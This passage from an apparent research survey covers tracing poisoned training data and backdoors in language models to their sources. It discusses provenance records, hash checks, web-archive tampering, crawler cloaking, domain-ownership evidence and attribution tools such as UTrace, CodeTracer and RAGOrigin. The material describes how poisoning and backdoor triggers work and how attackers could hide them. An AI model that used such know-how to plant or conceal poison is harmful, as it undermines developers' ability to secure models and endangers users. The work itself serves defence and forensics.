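In a final step, Ettinger and colleagues removed repeated passages from within documents. They divided the collection into 57 parts and looked in each part for passages of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once, keeping at least one copy. Suppose all 100 gardening pages contained the same trigger and recipe and were spread randomly over the 57 parts. If the software kept exactly one copy in each part that had any, about 47 pages would still have the recipe. The other 53 or so would be ordinary articles about roses, so a developer who wanted to find every page the attacker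 had planted would have to go back to the original crawl.

### Mixing, rewriting and packing

Developers often take data from other people's datasets, so a record may have to pass through several datasets. Olmo 3's mix includes scientific papers from Proof-Pile-2, which took them from another dataset, RedPajama. It also includes mathematical web pages from FineMath, a dataset re-extracted from Common Crawl to preserve the formulas. If any of these datasets leaves out a field, the datasets built from it lose that field too.

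When a language model rewrites a page, the training text no longer matches the stored copy. The developer can still trace the text to that page if the software copies the original document's identifier to the new version. This is harder when a model combines several documents, and impossible when it writes from a general instruction with no source document. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on generated text adds a second layer of unknown sources, because the model that wrote the text had its own training data. If that model had a backdoor, the poisoned page might never have been in the developer's corpus.

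Before training, software converts the documents to tokens and joins them into long files of numbers. Dolma's software also creates a table for each file. According to Dolma's *Tokenization Tool*, each row gives a document's start and end positions, the path to its original file and its identifier. If a suspicious passage begins at token 5,000,200, the developer finds the row whose range includes that position, then uses the identifier to look up the document's web address.

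Without the table, this link is hard to restore. Olmo 3's training software, OLMo-core, has a function in *Source code for olmo_core.data.utils* that rebuilds the start and end positions of documents from the markers between them. But the markers contain no identifiers, so the developer would have to match the text against the original files.

A single training sequence can contain text from several documents. NVIDIA's *datasets package* describes software that fills a sequence of fixed length with tokens from consecutive documents in a shuffled list. A sequence might start with the end of a tax guide and finish with the beginning of a gardening page. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* describes another method, fitting whole documents together where possible and either cutting off or splitting those that are too long. This affects attribution because some of the large runs scored sequences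 instead of documents. A harmless page could look suspicious only because it shared a high-scoring sequence with poisoned text.

A developer that wants to know when the model saw a document also needs the order of the data. In MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, the random seed, the share of the data assigned to each machine and the step number determine which record comes next. With those values and the original files, the developer can reconstruct the order without having logged every batch. By default, the software also ignores the loss on highly repetitive sequences, so a document can be in a batch without contributing to training.

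Preserving the training order is no use without the matching data. A Hugging Face page provides the shuffled indices used to train an earlier English model, so that others can replay the same order, but it lists the matching dataset's location as a folder on the project's own computer system.

Ettinger and colleagues describe the data mixes released with Olmo 3 as reconstructions of what they sampled during training. The mixes include all the tokens used and every document that contributed at least one token. An outsider can therefore check whether a page was in the data, but a document's presence doesn't prove that the model trained on all of it.

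### Hash checks

For a dataset published as a list of addresses, a hash mismatch is weak evidence of poisoning, because web files change so often.

Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M images from 2018, so they could measure how many had changed. When they downloaded the images again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original hashes and the other 1.8 million had changed. Most of these changes were probably innocent, because websites often crop, resize or re-encode their pictures, and a separate search of the same dataset found no attack. However, Carlini and colleagues do not report checking the changed images one by one.

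A user who rejected every mismatch would be safe from split-view poisoning but would lose about two-thirds of the dataset. Checking perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M provides, would keep more of it because they stay the same when an image changes only slightly. However, an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

Hashes also protect only people who check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already included cryptographic hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each dataset, only one of the six checked the hashes. After they reported this, the makers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the images. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

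With hashes added later, investigators can detect only changes made after the hashes were calculated. The original files for LAION-400M were not saved, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, the replacement would match its hash.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest a public log of every address, caption and hash in a dataset, similar to the logs that browsers use to check websites' security certificates. The log would make it harder for a dataset's maker, or someone who had broken into the maker's systems, to secretly give users different versions.

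### A search for past attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that someone had already poisoned a dataset through expired domains. This is a rare published example of searching a released dataset for a malicious source, although it was not a traceback because they had no bad model output to start from.

They looked for domains whose images and owners had both changed since the dataset's release. They used whois records, which are public registration data, to find when each domain was last purchased. They then investigated the domains they found.

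An audit can detect changed images by comparing either hashes or embeddings. Comparing hashes catches every change, including harmless ones. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an image model uses to represent a picture's content, does not flag most small changes. But an attacker might be able to alter a picture without changing its embedding much.

The audit of CC-3M covered every domain with more than ten images. The embeddings led to one suspicious domain. It belonged to a squatter, someone who buys domain names to profit from them, and it returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing hashes added two more, but neither had really changed owners. Their registrations had lapsed for a time, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

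Further investigation established that all three matches were false alarms. The squatter's domain met both conditions and was serving the wrong pictures to anyone who downloaded the dataset, but the content of those pictures made it look harmless. The two lapsed registrations show that a new date in a domain record does not prove there is a new owner.

Carlini and colleagues compared the original November 2021 version of LAION-400M with their own downloads from April and August 2022. They counted an image as modified if the similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

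| Download | Modified images | Domains with at least one modified image |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 175 million | 4.1 million of 5.6 million |
| August 2022 | 183 million | 4.2 million of 5.6 million |

By August, about 45% of the images had changed, far too many to inspect, so the researchers examined a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified images. None of the sampled domains appeared malicious. Many still belonged to their original owners, were for sale or had hidden registration details.

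The sample was small compared with the number of domains. If it had contained 3,000 randomly chosen domains and no attacks, the true share of malicious domains could still have been as high as 0.1% (at 95% confidence), or about 4,200 domains. Including the domains with the most changes made the search more likely to catch a large attack, but it could easily have missed poison spread thinly over many small domains.

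Because the original files were missing, the researchers could compare only embeddings and could not check the old images against the new ones by eye. An image altered enough to poison a model, but not enough to lower the similarity below 0.99, would not have counted as modified. If an attacker had replaced an image and restored it between two downloads, the comparison would not have detected the change.

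An investigator with a text corpus from Common Crawl is in a better position, because the archive still has the file the crawler fetched. But innocent changes to pages are just as common in this case, so the investigator would still need to check who owned the domain and read the pages.

### Disclosure rules and private records

Disclosure rules require much less detail than a traceback needs. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers that scraped the web must describe their crawlers and the period of collection. They must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

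The template does not require page addresses, fetch times or hashes for individual documents. An attacker's small site could fall below the cutoff, as could many of the sites whose comment sections an attacker had used. For a listed site, an outsider would learn that the developer scraped it at some point during the collection period, but not which pages the developer took or what they contained.

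The data-security guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies is closer to what an investigator needs. It recommends, but does not require, tracking where data came from and how it moves through an AI system, using a cryptographically signed database in which nobody can change or delete earlier entries. Such a database would also address Shan and colleagues' concern that someone might tamper with provenance logs.

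Little is publicly known about what records the largest closed developers keep. Hohensinner and colleagues reviewed 95 publications on the origins and tracing of training data, and report that major developers keep their data sources and training processes secret for commercial reasons. The review doesn't cover data security, so it doesn't assess whether private records would be good enough to investigate poisoning.

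The *xGen-small Technical Report*, from the software company Salesforce, is a rare public description of a company's internal scrape records. The pipeline stores the address, crawl time, language and hash of every document before filtering or deduplication. These are all the fields an investigator would want from a provenance record at that stage. The report is evidence that a commercial developer can keep such records for a web-scale corpus, but it does not show whether other companies do.

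## Studies of web archives and domain records as evidence

A provenance record gives an address and a time, but it comes from the developer or the crawl the developer used, so a site owner accused of planting poison could say it is wrong. A copy of the page in an independent archive might settle the dispute. If the developer kept only the extracted text, the archive might also hold the only surviving copy of the original page.

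### Capture and replay

The best-known archive is the Internet Archive, which lets people view old pages through its Wayback Machine. Its crawlers download pages, follow the links they find, and save the servers' responses. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) explains that most archives keep these responses in WARC files, which hold the content together with technical details of each request and reply.

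A web page usually consists of many files. The main HTML file holds most of the text and links to the images, style sheets and scripts that the browser loads. An archive's crawler may fetch those other files minutes or months after the main one. When somebody views the archived page, replay software reassembles it by rewriting the links so that the browser loads each file from the archive, using the capture closest in time to the main file's. The viewer sees only the main file's date.

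### Pages that never existed as shown

*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) gives the example of a weather forecast page captured on 9 December 2004. The replayed page combined icons for cloud and rain with a satellite image of clear skies, which the archive had captured nine months later. The page had 128 embedded parts, and the captures used to rebuild it spanned 8.3 years.

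An image captured later than its page can still be accurate, because a logo, for example, can stay the same for years. To check, Ainsworth and colleagues use the "last modified" date that many servers send with a file. Suppose an archive captured a page in March and one of its images in June. If the server reported that the image had last changed in February, the same image was already there in March. If it had last changed in April, the replayed page shows something that no visitor saw in March. The test depends on the server reporting the date correctly, and many servers send no date.

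In a 2015 talk, *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages*, Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel applied this test to a sample of 4,000 web addresses, of which 68.9% were in an archive. They took at most one capture of each address per month, which gave 82,425 usable page captures. With the Wayback Machine's usual rule of choosing the capture closest in time, they could show that 47.0% of the embedded parts had existed when the archive captured the main page and that 7.6% had not. The rest were uncertain. At least 5% of the pages contained a provable error.

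*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) reports that at most 38.7% of replayed pages were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete. Requiring completeness is a harsh standard for an investigator, since a page missing one icon counts as incomplete.

These errors matter less for a language model's training data than for a screenshot presented in court, because the text in a crawl normally comes from the main HTML file, and the date on the replayed page is correct for that file. The risk is greater when a page loads text separately, as many comment sections do. The replayed page could then show an article from March above comments from August. It could also show text that a crawler such as Common Crawl's, which doesn't run scripts, never collected.

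### Archived pages changed from outside

*Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) showed that outsiders could change how some archived pages appear to viewers. The researchers chose a 2011 capture of the Reuters website that relied on a file from a domain nobody owned any longer, and they bought that domain. They could then replace text and images on the archived page for everyone who viewed it through the Wayback Machine. They switched the demonstration off after confirming that it worked.

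Lerner and colleagues showed that an attacker can change how an archived page appears without breaking into the archive. Most such attacks leave the stored files untouched and exploit weaknesses in replay, for example when an archived page loads something from the live web or when a later capture fills a gap in an old page. They found that a large fraction of archived pages had at least one such weakness, but in most cases only the owner of a particular domain could exploit it. The Internet Archive responded by telling browsers not to load outside material into archived pages and by adding a feature that lists when it captured each part of a page.

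In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested whether site operators could manipulate the archived record of their own sites. They used pages they had made themselves and tested eight archives, including the Wayback Machine. Every archive had at least one weakness that let a site's operator either mislead the archive during capture or change how the archived page looked afterwards. An attacker who had prepared the gardening pages in this way might be able to make the archived copies look harmless after the model's release. The experiments did not measure how often anyone does this.

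The people who run an archive can also alter it. In February 2026, Wikipedia blacklisted links to Archive.today, whose operators are anonymous. According to Tom's Hardware, the operators had reportedly edited archived copies of somebody else's blog post as part of a feud with a security blogger. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, points readers to the evidence of altered captures that the editors had discussed. An investigator should therefore look for a copy of the page in another archive, but often there isn't one. Only 29.5% of the addresses in the 2015 sample were in several archives.

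### Hashes and stored files

One way to detect tampering with an archived page is to hash it and check later that the hash is the same. Aturban and colleagues tested this on 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives. They replayed each page 39 times over about 14 months in an automated browser, each time calculating one hash from the page and all its embedded parts. They left out archive banners and rewritten links, which they expected to change.

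Even so, 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash, and 16.06% produced a different hash on every download. About 40% had changed by the second download, two days after the first.

Most of the causes they identified were not malicious. One government page picked its banner picture at random from three. One archive used an outside service that disguised email addresses differently on every visit. In another case, viewing a page changed the archive, because the browser's request for a missing image prompted the Internet Archive to fetch it from the live web. The image was in the archive the next day.

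A changed hash of a replayed page is therefore almost useless as evidence of tampering, which makes disputes hard to resolve. Aturban and colleagues describe an American television host who said in 2018 that somebody had tampered with her old blog or its archived copies. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages, but no independent service could verify that the copies were unchanged. The owner of a suspected poison site could also claim that somebody had tampered with the site or its archived copies.

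The stored file is better evidence than the replayed page. It holds what the server sent, before the archive rewrote any links, and it doesn't depend on other files captured at other times. A developer can check it against the training document in the same way as a Common Crawl record. The raw HTML also shows where on the page a passage was. If the poison was in the comment section, the file may include the commenter's user name and the date of the comment, which text extraction could have removed.

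Many archives let users request the raw version of a page, but Aturban and colleagues found that these requests don't always return the original. Three of the 17 archives in their study would not or could not supply unmodified files. A raw request can also return a capture from the wrong date. In November 2017, the researchers requested and received the raw August 2008 capture of a church's homepage. When they repeated the request in December, the Internet Archive redirected them to a 2009 capture with different content. An investigator therefore has to check the date of the file received as well as the date requested.

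The Internet Archive publishes hashes of its stored files, which are more useful than hashes of replayed pages. Two of its crawling tools can record different hashes for identical content if one received the file in compressed form. Investigators would need to check for this before treating a mismatch between the Archive's hash and a developer's as a sign of different content. The 88.45% figure doesn't apply to stored files, because Aturban and colleagues hashed whole pages with all their parts, and a single raw HTML file has far fewer ways to change.

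### Missing pages and missing captures

An archive can help only if it captured the page. In *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), the Internet Archive took addresses from several studies of dead links and looked them up in the Wayback Machine. The largest set in the paper's table from outside the archive is from the Pew Research Center, which sampled pages from Common Crawl and links from Wikipedia.

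| Sample | Addresses | Source of the sample | Dead on the live web | Dead but archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, all pages | 5.4 million | Common Crawl and Wikipedia | 26% | 16% |
| Pew, general pages | 1 million | Common Crawl | 27% | 13% |
| Links in 2013 New York Times articles | 88,000 | Wayback Machine | 40% | 38% |
| Old Dominion University | 27.3 million | Wayback Machine | 65% | 65% |

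The last two rows make the archive look much better than it is, because researchers drew those samples from its own holdings. The general pages from Pew are the closest match to a training corpus, and about half of the dead ones were missing from the Wayback Machine. Another 18% of all the Pew pages were still online but not archived, so they would be lost if their sites closed.

Estimates of how many pages disappear also depend on the sample. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, compare two estimates for addresses from 2013. Pew found that 38% were dead a decade later, and the marketing software company Ahrefs found 66%.

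An address can also keep working while its content changes, as in the running example. The Internet Archive's analysis checked only status codes, so it would count the gardening address as alive if the bicycle shop's server returned a normal page. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) found that the content had changed for more than 75% of the web references it examined in scholarly papers. A live page is therefore poor evidence of what a crawler saw there months earlier.

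Coverage figures can also mislead an investigator because an address counts as archived if the archive has even one capture, whatever its date. Suppose an archive captured the gardening site in January and again in June, while the developer's crawler visited in March. If the poison is in both captures, it was probably there in March too. If it is in neither, somebody could still have added it in February and removed it in May.

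Popular sites have far fewer gaps of this kind. Gizmodo, citing the journalism publication Nieman Lab, reported that the Wayback Machine made 1.2 million captures of 100 major news homepages between 1 January and 15 May 2025, or about 89 a day for each homepage. From 17 May to 1 October, the total fell by 87% to 148,628, or about 11 a day for each. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, confirmed that some archiving projects had broken down in May. A news homepage with 11 captures a day is still well documented, but a hobby site could easily go months without one. If a similar breakdown stopped a hobby site's only capture due that spring, fixing the archiving project later would not recover the missed page.

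Archives also move and fail. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (Aturban, Nelson and Weigle, 2021) followed the same 17 archives and found that four changed their web addresses during the study without leaving an automatic way to find the new ones. The moves affected 537 of the 1,981 sampled pages held by those four. The researchers found 517 of these again, with changes to details such as the capture time, but never found the other 20. An archive may also remove captures at a site owner's request. A missing capture therefore doesn't show that a page never existed, and an investigator who finds a useful capture should save a copy.

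### Sites that block archives

Publishers have recently begun to block web archives because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archived copies. Reddit barred the Wayback Machine in 2025. In February 2026, Graham responded in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) to reports that The Guardian, The New York Times and Reddit were limiting or blocking archiving. By April, 241 sites were blocking the Internet Archive's crawler, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reported that the blocking had spread further among local newspapers.

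These counts cover a tiny part of the web, but the affected sites include large sources of text with public comment sections or user posts. For pages published after a block, the developer's own copy may be the only one. Older captures can still show what a site used to contain.

A site's owner can also list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Kirchner and colleagues found that none of the eight archives followed this file when a user asked them to save a page. Blocking crawlers at the server is more effective because the server doesn't send them the page.

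### Different content for different crawlers

A server can choose what to send depending on who requests a page. Kirchner and colleagues measured how easily a server can recognise archive crawlers. For each test, they generated a new, unguessable web address and asked one archive to save it, so the first visitor had to be that archive's crawler. They ran at least 195 tests per archive.

Six of the eight archives used at most four IP addresses each. The Wayback Machine used 19, all in one network, and all of them had appeared by the 21st saved page. Only Archive.today was hard to recognise by its addresses. It used 47 across 27 networks, and new ones were still appearing when the study ended. The study covered pages saved on request, so it doesn't show whether the archives' routine crawls are as easy to recognise.

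If a server sends an archive a harmless page, the archive will store that page accurately but have no trace of the other version. An archived page about roses, with no trigger and no soup, therefore wouldn't prove the developer's record wrong. The two records can also differ when a server treats both crawlers alike. For example, Poison Fountain changes its text so often that crawlers visiting a minute apart would normally store different pages.

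A match between the developer's copy of a page and an archived copy is much stronger evidence than a mismatch. If an archive's crawler independently received the same poisoned page in the same week, the developer is unlikely to have invented it or damaged it in processing. But the Internet Archive has loaded recent Common Crawl data into the Wayback Machine, which is why nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of Pew's general sample were there. If the developer trained on Common Crawl, a matching page in the Wayback Machine could therefore be the same capture rather than an independent one. Capture times that agree to the second would be a warning sign of this.

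### Who held the domain

Once an investigator knows what a page contained, the next step is to find out who controlled the domain at that time. Public registration records list the registrar and the dates of the domain's creation, last update and expiry. They often used to include the holder's name and contact details. Registrars have hidden most personal details since the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, and many holders had already paid for privacy services. Some companies sell old copies of these records, which may show a holder's name.

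The creation date can show that a domain lapsed. If the record for the gardening domain has a creation date in August, somebody re-registered the name five months after the March crawl. That makes the bicycle shop's owner less likely to have written the poison, but doesn't rule the owner out, because a former holder can re-register a lapsed name, as happened with the two false alarms in Carlini and colleagues' audit. An old creation date is also inconclusive, since a domain normally keeps its date when the holder sells it.

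The domain name system (DNS), which connects each domain to the servers behind it, provides another set of dates. The live system gives only current records, but some companies and researchers keep logs of past ones. An investigator can compare these logs with the server address that Common Crawl stored with the page. A move to a new server may mean that the domain has a new owner or that the same owner found a cheaper hosting company. Unrelated sites often share a server, so two domains at one address don't necessarily belong to the same person.

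Public certificate logs list the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, with the domain names they cover and the dates they are valid. Most of these certificates don't name the site's owner, and hosting companies often renew them automatically. The logs can also miss parts of a site. Kirchner and colleagues kept their test addresses out of the logs by using a certificate that covered all of a site's subdomains without listing them.

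Together, these records can narrow down when a domain changed hands, though none is conclusive alone. Suppose the archive shows advice on growing roses until June and a "for sale" notice in July. The registration has a creation date in August, and in the same week the domain moves to a new server and gets a new certificate. A change of owner in August would then be by far the simplest explanation. The records would still not include either owner's name. The registrar and the hosting company may have payment details for both owners, but they usually release such details only in response to a legal demand.

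DSHR's Blog (2024) quotes a Pew study which found that 25% of the pages Pew had collected from 2013 to 2023 were gone by October 2023. For 16% of all the pages, the rest of the site still worked, so an investigator could at least contact its current operator, but for the other 9% the whole domain had stopped working.

### From the domain to the author

Even a complete ownership history shows only who held the domain, and the holder may not have written the page. An intruder can add pages to a website without changing its registration, server or certificate. A forum, blog platform or news site with comments may be registered to a company that publishes text by thousands of people.

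Private parties hold most of the evidence that distinguishes these cases. A site's logs may show who logged in, which account created a page and where the connection came from, but small sites often keep such logs only briefly. A developer who discovers the backdoor six months after the crawl may ask for them too late. Public captures can provide some indirect evidence. If the 100 gardening pages appeared overnight on a site that had published one article a month for years, a break-in or a sale would be worth investigating before accusing the long-standing owner.

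Wikipedia provides much better evidence because its public history keeps every revision and links each one to an account or an IP address. Investigators don't need to know who owns the domain or rely on an outside archive having captured the page at the right moment.

An old revision of a page can still be displayed with newer material. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) describes how MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, showed old revisions with the current versions of their images, scripts and style sheets. This has little effect on tracing a backdoor to an article's text, because MediaWiki stores the text of each revision separately.

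The recorded account also may not reveal who the editor is. Most editors use pseudonyms, one person can run several accounts, and an IP address may belong to a school or company with hundreds of users. The editor may even have copied the poisoned sentence in good faith from another website, and the investigator must then start again with that site's address.

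## Prototypes that report a source

Most attribution methods return training examples, and the developer must then look up where each one came from. A few prototypes return something closer to a source, such as a dataset, a contributor or the document that supports an answer. Most of these prototypes work only if somebody prepared for an investigation, often before training began.

### Models that name their own datasets

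Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, trained models to report which dataset a response came from. The developer adds two kinds of new token to the model's vocabulary: a tag for each dataset and a single debug key. The model then trains on every example in two forms. The ordinary form has only the prompt and the answer. The debug form has the key before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer, so the model learns to add a tag whenever the key is present. The total loss is

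L = L_standard + β · L_debug,

where β sets how much the debug form counts. The key works in the same way as a backdoor trigger, and Mo and colleagues designed it to.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B with five datasets covering invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, safety and hazardous knowledge. On new questions, the models gave the right tag 95.9% and 95.7% of the time, averaged over the datasets. A separate 1-billion-parameter model, trained only to sort text by dataset, did slightly better, at 98.0% and 98.6%. The five subjects are so different that a model could get most of the tags right by recognising the topic, without any information about which data had shaped its answer.

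Mo and colleagues also turned some of the questions into multiple choice, with single-letter answers. Methods that match the answer against the training text failed on these, while the tagged models still did well. But the models still had access to the question, which reveals the subject. In another test, each answer drew on two sources. The researchers sampled ten responses per question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among them, which happened at least 99.6% of the time. They did not penalize wrong tags, although these would mislead an investigator.

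None of these tests used planted poison, so it is unclear which tag a backdoored answer would get. If a tax question containing "copper teapot Thursday" produces a soup recipe, the model might give the tag for its tax data, for a cookery collection or for the data that included the gardening pages. Even the right tag could be too broad. If all the web text shared one tag, the developer would learn only that the poison came from the web.

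Mo and colleagues also tried 199 tags for individual authors and 14 for categories of harmful content, and the models did better than the methods they were compared with. It is still unclear whether tagging would work with millions of overlapping sources. The developer must add the tags during training, so the method can't help with a finished model. Someone who fine-tunes the model later could also teach it to give false tags.

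### Blame among known contributors

In collaborative training, several organisations, such as hospitals, supply private data for a shared model, so the possible culprits are few and known by name. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) ranks these contributors by their responsibility for a misclassified input and can flag as responsible those whose scores exceed a threshold.

UTrace compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the misclassified input, using the cosine similarity score that Hammoudeh and Lowd introduced. It adds up the similarities over several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. It then scores each contributor by averaging only the k highest scores among their examples, because an average over all of them would hide a small amount of poison. Suppose 32 of a contributor's 5,000 pictures are poison and score 0.8, while the rest score 0.1.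 The average over all the pictures is about 0.104, barely above an innocent contributor's 0.1. With k = 32, the value Rose and colleagues found suitable for several attacks, this contributor would score 0.8.

Most of the tests had ten contributors, between one and four of them malicious. Rose and colleagues used the mistakes of unpoisoned models to set the threshold so that the tool would flag an innocent contributor about 0.1% of the time. The table shows the share of malicious contributors that the tool flagged in tests on CIFAR-10 images.

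| Attack | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible trigger, false labels) | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation (false labels for similar pictures) | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew (correct labels, subtle changes) | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor with correct labels) | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The ranking was often right even when the tool identified nobody as malicious. In the Witches' Brew tests, a malicious contributor always ranked first, including when there were four of them. An investigator would have known whom to examine first, but the score was not high enough to support an accusation.

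UTrace also works when the poison is redundant, which is a problem for methods that remove one contributor's data and check whether the mistake goes away. For a given set of weights, a gradient score doesn't depend on how many copies of the poison exist. When Rose and colleagues designed attacks to exploit weaknesses in the removal method, that method's ranking became much worse, while UTrace's stayed nearly perfect.

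The model's owners have to save checkpoints, learning rates and compressed gradients during training. In the private version, several servers compute on data that none of them can read alone. Preparing the gradients for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours under the weaker of two security assumptions, and each traceback then took under a minute on a local network.

A web crawl has far more contributors. The pictures in LAION-400M came from about 5.6 million domains, so a threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 5,600 innocent domains. UTrace also assumes that the operators already know who supplied each example, which an investigator working with scraped text has to find out.

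### From an answer to a document

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested whether a tool could find the document that supports a model's answer. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that don't exist, and several rewritten versions of them, then continued pretraining nine models on these texts. The models had about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Since the models could not have learned these facts elsewhere, the researchers knew the right source for every answer.

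The researchers also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that only measures text similarity would tend to rank these highly. The study's main tool is a small neural network that learns to place an answer close to the documents that support it and far from the anti-documents. The researchers trained it on answers linked to 80% of the articles and tested it on answers linked to the other 20%.

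The tool ranked a correct document in its top ten for 77.2% of plain questions, compared with 55.7% for the best of eleven existing text-retrieval methods. When the researchers reworded the questions indirectly, the rates fell to 17.7% and 12.0%. Across all five ways of asking, the rates averaged 52.2% and 37.3%.

The study did not include poison, and its definition of a source would cause problems in a backdoor investigation. The gardening pages contain a recipe for leek soup, but so do thousands of cookery sites, and any of them could support the model's answer. Poison of the kind in *Winter Soldier* doesn't contain the answer at all. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer. A developer could train the tool after the model's release, but only on answers whose sources are already known.

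In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) traced backdoors planted in code-completion models. They fine-tuned a model on 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub, usually mixed with 20 poisoned ones. The resulting model suggested insecure code after the trigger.

CodeTracer starts from a reported prompt and its bad completion. An outside language model writes a structured description of the insecure behaviour, including a short code sample. A second program divides every training file into functions and finds the 500 files containing the functions most similar to the sample. The outside model then checks each file for the same insecure behaviour. The tool doesn't need gradients, and each traceback takes less than a minute and costs about $0.33.

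CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in the main tests, which covered eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code. An adapted version of Shan and colleagues' clustering tool missed 17% to 89%. When Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files and fine-tuned the model again, the backdoor worked at most 3% of the time.

The tool found nearly all the poisoned files, but in one test it also flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean ones. That is a false-positive rate of only 0.05%, but the data contained just 20 poisoned files, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. The tool looks for matching behaviour, not for evidence that a file changed the model, so it may have flagged some files that contained the same insecure code by accident. It would also have trouble with the soup recipe, which is harmless in itself and common on the web.

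Gao and colleagues introduce the problem by asking "who planted the bug?", but CodeTracer identifies only the training file, not the repository, the edit that introduced the code or the account responsible. The poison entered during fine-tuning, and the researchers assumed that the pretrained model was clean.

### Checking the trainer

A provenance record is useful only if the developer trained on the data it lists. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a check called Proof-of-Training-Steps, which is meant to catch a developer who lies about this.

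The trainer gives an auditor the weights before and after a training step, along with the batch of data and the settings. The auditor repeats the step from the starting weights, updating only the output layer and sometimes a few layers before it to save time, and compares the result with the trainer's updated weights. If the trainer was honest, the two should be almost identical. A difference above a set threshold suggests that the trainer used other data or ran extra steps.

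Seddik and colleagues tested the audit on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters during fine-tuning. When a trainer declared a clean batch but had poisoned 10% of it, checking the output layer alone revealed a clear difference in most of the models. Llama 3.2 1B showed a clear difference only when 50% of the batch was poisoned, though checking more layers helped. The audit sometimes ran three times as fast as the training step. It also caught trainers who secretly ran up to three extra steps on poisoned data.

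This check would not detect the gardening pages. The developer in the example scraped them unknowingly and would list them in the declared batch. The auditor would train on the same pages, get the same weights and approve the step. The check addresses Shan and colleagues' worry about false or altered logs, but it doesn't show where a document came from or whether it is malicious.

It also requires the trainer and auditor to use the same hardware and random seeds, and to save the weights around every step they check. Seddik and colleagues have not tested it on pretraining or against a dishonest trainer who spreads a little poison over many batches. Souly and colleagues found that scattered poisoned documents plant a backdoor more effectively than concentrated ones.

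### Systems that retrieve documents

Many AI products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the product searches a database when a user asks a question and gives the model the passages it finds. An attacker can make the model give a false answer by poisoning the database, without changing the model's weights. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish attribution that keeps a record of where information came from, as RAG systems can, from attribution that looks for sources after the model has answered.

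A bad answer is much easier to trace here because the operator can log the handful of passages the model received, and the cause is probably among them. The operator can also test a suspect passage in seconds by removing it and asking the question again. Doing the same for a training document would require retraining the model.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGOrigin, a tool for operators who have the wrong answer and the database but no record of where the passages came from. RAGOrigin sorts the passages by similarity to the question and gives the model one small group at a time. It stops when at least half of the groups it has tried did not produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen candidates. It then scores each candidate on its similarity to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how likely it makes the wrong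 answer. It divides the candidates into two clusters by score and flags the higher-scoring one.

The main tests covered nine attacks on five databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, with five poisoned passages per question. RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of the clean candidate passages, missed at most about 1% of the poisoned ones, and took around two seconds per question. After the researchers deleted the flagged passages, almost none of the attacks worked. An earlier tool, RAGForensics, did well on some attacks but missed 79% of the poisoned passages in one attack on one database and 87% on another, because instructions in the poisoned text misled the language model it used as a judge. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) searches the retrieved passages for the exact characters responsible.

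These tools find poisoned text but don't identify its supplier. *RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) records the supplier when a passage enters the database. Each record holds the address, a name for the supplier, the time and a hash of the text. A digital signature lets anyone check that nobody has altered the record. One index finds the supplier of a suspect passage, and another lists everything a supplier has provided.

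The researchers tested the lookup on 500 poisoned and 500 clean passages. It returned a single source for 99% of the poisoned ones. The other five matched text that the database also held under an innocent source, and the system returned no source for them. Each lookup took about 79 millionths of a second. The hash has to match exactly, so when the researchers slightly altered half of the suspect passages, as might happen if an investigator copied them from an answer log, the share traced fell to about 50%. An investigator can avoid this by reading the passage from the database itself.

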